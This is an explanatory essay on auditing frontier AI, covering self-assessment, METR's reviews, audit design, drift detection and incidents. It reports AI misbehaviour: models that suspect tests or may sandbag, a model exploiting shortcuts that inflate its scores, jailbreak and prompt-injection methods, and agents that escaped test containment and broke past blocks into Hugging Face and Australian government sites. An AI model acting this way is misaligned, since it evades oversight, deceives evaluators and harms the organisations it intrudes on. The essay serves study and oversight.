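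Boeing first designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed. During certification, it extended MCAS to low speeds and gave it much more power over the aircraft's tail. In the Joint Authorities Technical Review of October 2019, experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and had been too little involved, to assess Boeing's work on it independently. They also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its employees who acted for the FAA.

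The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure gave more detail in its final report in September 2020. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and considered the result catastrophic. The usual assumption was that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the employees acting for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing also had a commercial reason to make MCAS seem unimportant, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX.

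Boeing had the relevant knowledge, but it did not reach anyone with both the independence and the power to act on it. An AI provider that tests its own model can fail in the same way, and it usually has no regulator to answer to. But the FAA was an outside body with legal authority to refuse certification, and it certified the aircraft anyway. The House committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour. An outside reviewer who sees little of the product, or whose superiors give way, may add nothing beyond formal approval.

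The investigations also did not lead the United States to abandon delegation. In December 2020, Congress instead required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, gave the FAA more control over who could act on its behalf, and prohibited interference with those people's work. Accident rates had also fallen for decades while delegation was in use. A single disaster can show how self-assessment fails, but it is not enough to estimate how often that happens.

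### METR's review of Anthropic's claim of low risk

METR's review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a more direct test, because an outsider examined a provider's conclusion about its own models. The conclusion concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report covers models that Anthropic used in July, including one it had not released.

Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It judged the expected harm from known misalignment to be low, and thought it very unlikely that it had missed severe, pervasive misalignment. It also argued that if its models were misaligned, its safeguards would probably stop most kinds of catastrophic harm. The company listed limitations, such as that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than it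 believed or might recognise tests more often than it thought. It rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

On 20 October, METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. It agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. The safety case for more capable models will have to rest on safeguards and training, the parts of the argument that METR found weak.

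The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Unpublished examples in an internal version of the report also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful expert who read only the published report would therefore have overestimated the monitoring.

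Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and ran no tests of their own for the review, so they would probably have missed any error in Anthropic's data that the report's text didn't reveal. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

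This case offers evidence for both sides. Anthropic's own process reached a conclusion that informed outsiders shared, so self-assessment might seem to have worked for judging whether the July models were dangerous. But the outsiders also reported a good reason to doubt that the same process would give warning of a dangerous model, and Anthropic let them publish their severe criticism.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

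Internal checks also depend on employees being willing to report bad news, and on how the company treats them afterwards. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the researchers give conflicting accounts of why.

When OpenAI fired three safety researchers, it described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company did not publicly explain what the three had done, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

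Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also warned in the letter that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

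The public record doesn't settle who is right. A company that gives outsiders access to its secrets needs rules about what employees may share, and it may be unable to describe a violation without revealing the protected information. If the researchers' account is accurate, people doing safety work lost their jobs over the kind of contact that makes outside review possible. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the case is little evidence of how it treats dissent. Even then, colleagues who don't know what was allowed may say less to evaluators or raise fewer objections internally, to be safe.

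A second dispute concerns OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had split up the team. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) noted that the assignment of this work to senior staff in existing teams was not in dispute. The new arrangement may be better or worse, but OpenAI's executives could make the change without anyone else's agreement, and outsiders learned of it from a newspaper.

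## What can an external audit establish before release?

A pre-market audit gives outsiders a few weeks to check a company's claims before anyone buys the product. Most outside work on foundation models has been narrower. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators have typically tested a snapshot of the model through an API, a connection for sending prompts and receiving answers. They have rarely seen the systems in which the company's staff use the model.

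### From the contract to the report

Suppose that in early June Marlow hires Calder, an invented audit firm, to examine Tern before its release in August. Marlow would like Calder to confirm that Tern is safe, but that claim is too broad to check, so they agree on narrower ones: that Tern won't give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, that the hacking filter stops at least 95% of attacks, and that Marlow is following its own safety framework. The contract also lists what Calder will leave out, such as Marlow's other models, and why. Calder writes down its questions and pass marks before it sees any results, so that it can't adjust them to fit. It keeps the right to widen the inquiry, because Marlow could otherwise use a narrow scope to keep a serious problem out of the report.

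Most of the pass marks come from Marlow's framework, since Calder has little else to use. No standard yet defines a rigorous AI audit, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* in September 2026. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks talk of auditing is ahead of the science. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies don't make structured claims about risk an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. If she is right, Calder can audit Marlow's claim about the filter, but it can offer little more than an informed opinion on loss of control.

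Calder should then be able to query several versions of Tern, including one with the filters off, which shows how much harm the model could do if the filters failed. Access to Tern's written reasoning is also useful because it can show why the model gave an answer. Marlow also supplies an overview of its safeguards, an organisation chart and written statements about Tern's training, but withholds some secrets. Documents may not help Calder much. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people.

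Calder begins with tests that Marlow has never seen and promises not to keep or train on. Some tests follow a fixed list, and in others experts improvise as attackers would. Calder's red team makes 250 attempts to get past the hacking filter. Marlow's own red team had succeeded in 2.8% of its attempts, so an equally skilled team should expect about seven successes. If all 250 attempts failed, that would suggest Calder's attacks were weak.

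Next, Calder repeats a sample of Marlow's tests. It picks 10 of the 40 simulated networks at random and runs Tern on them with the tools and number of tries that Marlow recorded. Tern breaks into five, compared with six in Marlow's file, and chance could easily explain the difference. When Calder gives Tern better tools, Tern breaks into eight. Marlow had therefore reported its test accurately, but the test had not shown everything Tern could do. Calder would have missed that limitation if it had only repeated Marlow's work.

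In July, Calder turns to the safeguards and the release decision. It checks that it is attacking the same filter customers will get, because testing a stricter version would make the result meaningless. It reads the draft release file and the log of concerns that employees raised, then interviews people from several teams to learn how Marlow makes decisions in practice. The file contains the dissent from the researcher who thought the 40 networks were too easy. An interview might reveal whether anyone pressed the researcher to withdraw it.

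Calder sends Marlow a draft of its report. Marlow can correct factual errors and supply missing evidence, and Calder records each objection with its reply so that readers can see whether Marlow persuaded it to drop a finding. METR did something similar when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research. It published the original and updated versions of its review, with an appendix on the differences. The update accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to its report, and METR promised another update if the actual changes affected its opinion. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed in their October review that Anthropic's feedback had led to minor changes in wording and an improvement in methodology.

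The final report gives the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and recommends repairs. Marlow's board receives the full report, but the public may get only a summary, along with Calder's statement that the summary is fair. If Marlow removes anything, readers need to know whether it mattered to the conclusions. For its November review of Anthropic's August report, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

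### A safe model and a compliant company

Calder could reach opposite conclusions about Tern and Marlow. Tern might be harmless even though Marlow skipped half of its procedures. Or Marlow might follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model because it had set its thresholds too high. Neither testing the model nor reviewing the company's conduct can therefore replace the other.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) examines how an outsider could check whether a company follows its safety framework. It distinguishes this compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk. An auditor can also judge whether a company's argument supports its conclusion. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic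 Risk Report* found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

A reviewer can judge compliance directly from the framework's text, which takes little effort but leaves a lot to interpretation. A more demanding method is to turn each promise into a control that somebody can check. For example, Marlow requires a model to be tested before staff use it. Calder could check this by requiring the log to contain a test result for the exact version in use, dated before the first employee used it. Marlow would fail this check, as its internal auditors also found. Calder could instead rate how mature each of Marlow's processes is, which would show more about the company's general habits but give a less definite answer about whether it followed this rule.

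Some promises are too vague for anyone to check. Homewood and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions on capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic would keep that promise whether or not it sought that input. Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing such clauses with commitments that specify when the company must act. A reviewer who can't tell whether a company has complied can say so in the report, which is more useful to readers than finding the company compliant despite the doubt.

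These reviews could vary widely in depth. In the least demanding version that Homewood and colleagues describe, a large accounting firm reads documents about how the company intends to govern itself, and the company then announces that it has been reviewed. The public would learn almost nothing about what employees actually do. In the most demanding version, subject experts join the accountants each year, and the reviewers can also examine internal reports, interview staff and inspect technical systems. The company delays certain development or release decisions until it complies in key areas, and it publishes a summary of the findings.

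Employees may withhold information in interviews because they fear retaliation or breaching their confidentiality agreements, or because a successful release would make their shares more valuable. But others may tell a reviewer about problems they never reported to senior managers. Homewood and colleagues base these points mostly on research into auditing in other industries, so it is hard to know which tendency would be stronger at an AI company.

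### The four AI Assurance Levels

The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 measure confidence in an audit's conclusion, not the safety of the company. An auditor could therefore find with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Duration and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Estimated readiness and cost |
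|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Feasible in January 2026; about $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; grey-box access, sample logs, safety documents, interviews across teams | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; hidden training runs | Early to mid-2026; $1 million or more |
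| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027; several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027; several million dollars a year |

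Brundage and colleagues called the cost estimates very uncertain, and they assumed that significant investment would begin soon when they gave readiness dates for the two highest levels. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for the most capable models generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-4 is meant for situations where the parties have strong reasons to cheat, such as a US-China agreement on AI safety.

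AAL-1 and AAL-2 differ mainly in where the evidence comes from. An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model being audited is the one customers use. Calder does much of this, but it has only about two months. To reach AAL-2 before Tern's release, it would probably have to start while Tern was still in training. For example, it could examine Marlow's governance and security in the spring and save June and July for the finished model.

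Brundage and colleagues counted METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. For that review, Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. By December 2026, nobody seems to have published an audit rated AAL-2, although the estimated date for that level had passed.

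Some of METR's later work comes close to an AAL-2 audit. To assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR received a private version of the company's risk report and extensive other non-public data. That is far more than an AAL-1 auditor needs, but the assessment concerned only one kind of risk, while an AAL-2 audit also covers the company's broader practices. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, this exposed several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. The access was again unusually deep, but an AAL-2 audit requires months of work.

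### Valid tests and useful reports

A test score can mislead even when the auditor has good access. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators first decide what claim they are testing, which might concern the most a model can do, how well its safeguards resist attack, or how it compares with another model. Comparing two models requires the same conditions for both. To find the most one model can do, evaluators should instead give it the best tools and instructions a capable user would have.

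These tools and instructions are part of the harness, the software that lets a model act, remember earlier steps and retry after a mistake. A poor harness can make a capable model look harmless, and so can a small budget, often measured in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. When the UK government's AI Security Institute raised the budget in its simulated hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI concludes that evaluators should describe such a score as the result for a particular budget, not as the limit of the model's ability.

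The same problem affects tests of safeguards. The institute's experts found a method that got GPT-5.5 to produce prohibited hacking material for every malicious request OpenAI supplied. They then built a harness that reused the method automatically. A tester who typed in ordinary harmful requests would have judged the safeguards to be much stronger.

Scores can also be too high. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that in some of its successes the model had exploited a shortcut instead of doing the task, and without these successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI tells evaluators to check whether the model had seen the answers during training, refused some tasks or did badly on purpose, and whether the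 tasks were possible at all.

OpenAI has an interest in how evaluators work because they test its models. But harder testing would tend to make those models look more dangerous, so this advice is less self-serving than it might seem. OpenAI does not try to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment, which is an important gap because concern about misalignment is one of the main reasons people want audits.

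Readers can judge a result only if the report explains how the evaluators got it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary to accompany each evaluation. It would state who the auditors were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed their work. It would also list the assumptions, the limitations and the changes that would make the findings obsolete. Calder might note on the card that the conclusions no longer hold if Marlow loosens the filter, as Marlow does in October.

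Staufer and colleagues checked how much of this information appeared in 20 reports that companies and outside evaluators published between 2023 and 2025. They scored each kind of information 0 if it was absent, 1 if the account was minimal and 2 if it was comprehensive. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for how the company selected and paid the evaluators. These scores measure the reporting, so a badly run test could score well if the report described it fully. The low score for access is still a serious problem, because when a model fails to help with a weapon in a test, readers need to know whether the model was unable to help or a filter stopped it.

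### What 300 failed attempts can prove

Suppose Calder's biologists make 300 attempts to get Tern, with its safeguards on, to give usable help with a biological weapon, and all 300 fail. If the attempts are independent and each has the same probability *p* of success, the probability that they all fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.99%. Calder can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the success rate per attempt. Statisticians approximate this bound by dividing three by the number of attempts.

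The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but auditors can't tell which from a clean result. If one attempt in 200 would succeed, Tern would still have a 22% chance of getting through the whole test without a failure.

Suppose that customers use Tern a million times a day. Nearly all of them want something harmless, but if one use in 10,000 is an attempt like Calder's, there are 100 attempts a day. Calder's result is compatible with a success rate of 1%, which would mean about one harmful success a day. That might be tolerable for some kinds of misuse, but it clearly isn't for biological weapons. To establish a bound of one success per million attempts in the same way, Calder would need about three million attempts without a success.

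An attacker can also try repeatedly. At a success rate just under 1%, 300 attempts would give a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Marlow could reduce this risk by closing the accounts of people who keep trying, but Calder's figure does not account for that safeguard unless Calder tests it too.

The calculation also assumes that the 300 attempts are independent. Calder's biologists might have had 30 ideas and reworded each ten times. If all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, Calder has in effect made only 30 attempts, and the upper bound rises to almost 10%.

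Most importantly, the bound applies only to attempts like those Calder made, not to techniques its testers never thought of. Someone who discovers a method like the one the UK institute found for GPT-5.5 might succeed nearly every time and could share it with others. More attempts of the same kind would make Calder's figure more precise without making such a discovery any less likely. Calder would do better to spend some of its time looking for new kinds of attack, even though it can't summarise the results in a single percentage.

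### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. It created situations in which the model understood that high scores might lead its developer to remove an ability or block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly. But according to OpenAI, in 52% of these samples its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control samples. The scores are reassuring, but the model might have answered honestly because it suspected that its honesty was being tested.

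Models may also respond differently depending on who seems to be asking. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported giving models the same tasks while varying the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but when the user seemed to work at an AI lab, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that such recognition is no longer visible in newer models, and that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

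Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that reviewing random interactions won't help auditors anticipate new problems. Both points seem right, and an auditor could combine random sampling with staged tests. Calder can't observe customers before the release, but Marlow's staff have been using Tern since May. A random sample of their transcripts would show how Tern behaves during real work, and staged tests would cover dangerous situations that have not come up yet.

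Neither approach can rule out a problem that nobody knows how to measure. Companies publish alignment test scores, but Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game the tests. She also doubts that anyone can confidently limit the risk even a few months ahead. METR set an explicit assessment window for its pilot study of four companies, from 16 February to 16 March 2026, so it could report on the AI agents in use during that month without implying that its findings would hold for later agents.

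### When testing causes harm

Auditors also have to make sure that their tests don't hurt anyone. In a hacking test, a model that often lacks the safeguards in customers' versions tries to break into computers, and in 2026 some of these attacks reached real organisations. In the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left Claude connected to the open internet. During internal testing, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access and then broke into Hugging Face. The UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, also reported an incident during its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

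An outside auditor therefore needs containment at least as good as the provider's. Calder should check that the test network is closed before each run, because telling Tern that it is in a simulation doesn't stop an attack from getting out. Calder should also watch the traffic leaving the network and be able to shut the test down at once. Calder and Marlow need to agree in advance on who will warn the victims if something escapes. Better tools and larger budgets make a hacking test more informative, but they also make an escape more dangerous, so auditors should improve their containment before they make their tests harder.

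## What must be checked after release?

Even if every finding in Calder's report was right in July, Marlow's changes mean that customers are using a different system by October. Marlow could also switch them to a newer checkpoint, a later snapshot from training, without changing the product's name. And customers find uses that nobody tested. If a tutoring company offers Tern to twelve-year-olds, Calder's work on malware and biological weapons won't show whether the children come to depend on it emotionally.

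### Four ways a sound finding can mislead

An auditor can be right about one part of a company while readers draw the wrong conclusion about the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four forms of it.

Portfolio blindness comes from examining only a company's most visible or best-behaved product. An AI company runs many models at once, including partner previews, research versions and models adapted for particular customers. Suppose Marlow sells a defence contractor a version of Tern that rarely refuses requests. Calder's findings about ordinary Tern would still be true, but anyone who applied them to Marlow as a whole would underestimate the danger.

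Configuration drift can make a finding obsolete even when the model's weights stay the same. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok served users on the social network X with altered instructions three times. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the other, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). Infrastructure bugs can have the same effect. In August and early September 2025, three of them made Claude's answers worse. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that the bugs went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

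Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together, which Brundage and colleagues call non-compositional safety. A hospital can let Tern read patients' records if Tern can't send them anywhere, or browse the web if it has no records to leak. If Tern can do both, a web page with hidden instructions might get it to send the records to a stranger. Calder could have tested each ability separately in July and found nothing wrong, because the risk arose only when Marlow combined them by connecting the browser.

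The last error, boundary mismatch, concerns security. Marlow might protect its public service well, with passwords, usage limits and abuse monitoring, but leave the servers that store Tern's weights poorly guarded. If a thief copied the weights, Calder's figure for the filter would no longer matter. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two leading AI companies.

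Only configuration drift necessarily involves a change after the audit. The other errors can exist on the day of release, but they also grow as a company adds products, tools and places where it stores its models. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to focus on the whole company, including its computing hardware, because records of its chip use could reveal a large model that nobody had mentioned.

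### Is it still the same model?

Ordinary software monitoring won't reveal most of these changes, because it checks for crashes and error messages, and a changed model still returns fluent answers. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) estimates that such drift takes from a day to several weeks to detect. It gives the example of March 2023, when developers noticed that GPT-4 was following instructions differently and writing code in a different style, though OpenAI had announced no update.

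Comparing a few answers doesn't help much, because a model chooses its words partly at random and rarely gives the same long answer twice. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compared batches of answers. Their main experiments used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia. For each prompt, they collected an average of ten answers from a reference copy of the model and another ten from the service under test.

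They then took pairs of answers to the same prompt and counted the positions at which both had the same token. If the two batches come from the same model, an answer should match answers from the other batch about as well as it matches answers from its own. The test measures the difference:

distance = (average match within batch A) + (average match within batch B) − 2 × (average match between A and B)

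A distance near zero suggests that the models are the same. To check whether a larger distance could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the batches many times and count how often the shuffled batches are at least as far apart as the original ones.

In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically caught a compressed or watermarked model about three times in four. It was much weaker at detecting the mildest compression. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed from the versions Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One version of Llama on Perplexity differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, did. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The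 paper discloses his role and states that none of the companies saw the results before publication.

Meta publishes Llama's weights, so anyone can run a reference copy. Marlow keeps Tern's weights secret, so Calder would have to save a large set of Tern's answers during the audit and compare later answers with them. Calder would also need to keep the prompts secret, because Marlow could otherwise recognise them and send them to the July version while everyone else got a newer one.

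Passing the test doesn't prove that nothing has changed, either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the same test to unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, and warns that a pass covers only the samples tested and doesn't certify that the service is honest.

Equality testing costs too much for some kinds of constant monitoring, and Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues developed a cheaper method. A model calculates a probability for every candidate for its next token, and some services report the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers repeatedly sent the letter "x", asked for a single token in reply and compared the average log probabilities over time. This could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for equality testing.

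Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services from ten companies for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. It is hard to know what these were, partly because the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. When the researchers asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details, though one of these added that it makes changes regularly. The method also needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on a large marketplace reported.

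Their 2026 paper removes that last limitation. With the randomness turned down, a model nearly always gives the same first token in reply to a given prompt, even after a small change to the model. For a few prompts, however, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the slightest change can switch which one the model gives. Chauvin and colleagues found such prompts for most of the services they tried. By tracking only those, they matched the accuracy of methods that need log probabilities, at about a thirtieth of the cost of comparable tests that use only the text.

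Calder can use these methods to detect that Tern has changed since July, but a new filter that makes Tern safer might trigger the same alert as a dangerous one.

### Has its behaviour got worse?

Someone has to rerun the safety tests to find out whether a change matters, and independent testers find this hard to sustain. According to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, a project called DailyBench ran a set of standard tests on five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. An AI company could easily afford that, so a lack of funding for outside monitoring seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the technology.

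The number of prompts depends on how small a change the tester wants to catch. Suppose that 1% of Tern's answers to a certain kind of question were harmful in July, and Calder wants to know if the rate has risen to 2%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power) and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (the 5% level). For two independent samples, the number of prompts needed in each is approximately

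*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives about 2,300 prompts in July and another 2,300 in October.

| Old rate | New rate | Prompts in each sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | about 280 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
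| 1% | 1.5% | about 7,700 |
| 1% | 1.1% | about 163,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | about 235,000 |

Detecting a rise half as large takes more than three times as many prompts. Rare harms also require large samples. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, Calder needs about 235,000 prompts in each sample to notice that the rate has doubled, and a person or a program has to grade every answer. Grading mistakes also increase the sample size needed. If an automatic grader wrongly marks 1% of the harmless answers as harmful, the sample needed to tell a 1% rate of harm from a 2% rate rises from about 2,300 prompts to about 3,900.

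Calder can reduce the number by choosing harder questions. If it picks prompts on which Tern fails 10% of the time, it needs only about 200 in each sample to detect a rise to 20%. This would give a good early warning, but it wouldn't show how often ordinary customers get harmful answers. Marlow could estimate that from its own traffic, since Tern handles a million requests a day. Calder could do the same only if Marlow let it sample real conversations, with protection for customers' privacy.

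Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If Calder ran this test every day at the 5% level, it should expect about 18 a year even if Tern never changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used a much stricter rule, counting a change only when their measure rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A strict rule produces fewer false alarms but will miss gradual changes. Calder could use a lenient rule for deciding when to collect more data and a strict one for telling the public that something is wrong.

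### What outside researchers can find

Repeated tests only measure failures that someone has already thought of. Outside researchers might find others, but their work can look exactly like an attack. A researcher who wants to know how often Tern writes malware has to ask for malware hundreds of times. Marlow's monitoring system ought to close an account used this way, and Marlow might even sue the researcher.

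Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which would protect people who test models in good faith, provided they follow established good practice. Without that condition, a criminal could claim to be a researcher, and the protection might be so broad that nobody is liable for real harm. Marlow could set up a safe harbour voluntarily, for example by registering researchers, promising not to sue or ban them, and requiring them to report dangerous findings privately first.

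Third parties already do most of the careful published work on some subjects. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compares 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 third-party evaluations on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of data labellers and content moderators. The developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact had declined. Third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously.

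The difference in rigour may partly reflect how the researchers chose their sources. In an earlier version of the study, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) say they kept only the peer-reviewed outside papers from their searches, but collected developers' material of all kinds, including blog posts and press releases. They also measured what developers reported, and a company may run tests it never publishes.

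Their other main finding is less open to this objection. An outsider can test a model for bias by asking it questions, but only the developer can say with authority where the training data came from, what the model cost or who did the moderation work. In interviews, developers said they give such disclosures low priority unless disclosure helps sell the product or a rule requires it. Giving outside researchers more access would therefore reveal little about these subjects.

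### Incidents

An incident can reveal a danger that no test covered, if somebody notices it and investigates. When an agent running on Tern deletes a customer's files in November, Marlow's investigators need to know which version of Tern was running, what instructions and tools it had, and what it did at each step. They then have to reproduce the failure, find its cause and look for other customers with the same problem. An outside reviewer can repeat this work only if Marlow kept the logs and can still run that configuration.

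Users often give the first warning of a problem. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that users began complaining about Claude's answers in early August 2025, but the company couldn't easily tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and found three bugs.

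OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) discloses a more serious case, in which the company's models accessed Australian government websites in unauthorised ways in June. One of the sites was a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-misses, describes an agent that was researching spending on medicines and got past repeated blocks into non-public areas. No personal Medicare information is known to have been lost.

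OpenAI learned of the suspected breaches in mid-August, about two months later, while it was reviewing its training and testing after the break-in at Hugging Face. It then waited until 10 September to notify Medicare. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company wanted to give a full account and later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also complained that OpenAI's only notification was an email to a general government inbox.

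The two delays call for different remedies. Better monitoring might have caught the access in June, and OpenAI says its current system would have detected it and called in staff for an urgent review. An outside auditor could test this claim by replaying the June activity through that system. OpenAI has also blocked live internet access in the environments involved. The wait after mid-August was not a detection problem, and a rule requiring a short provisional report could have prevented it. Such a report might contain errors, but it would let the victim check its own systems while the developer finished investigating.

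OpenAI also decided which incidents were worth reporting. Smalley and Greig note that it considered a fourth case, at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, too minor to meet its disclosure criterion because the access "seemed consistent with public access". That may well be right, but an outsider would need the logs to confirm it. Days later, OpenAI disclosed another hack of an Australian government agency (ABC News, *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, 2026). The number of incidents a company reports therefore depends on how hard it looks as well as on how its models behave, so a company that reports none may have searched less.

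### Models that act before release

The models in the Australian case were still being trained and evaluated internally, so a pre-market audit could have come too late, and monitoring customers' use would not have caught the breaches.

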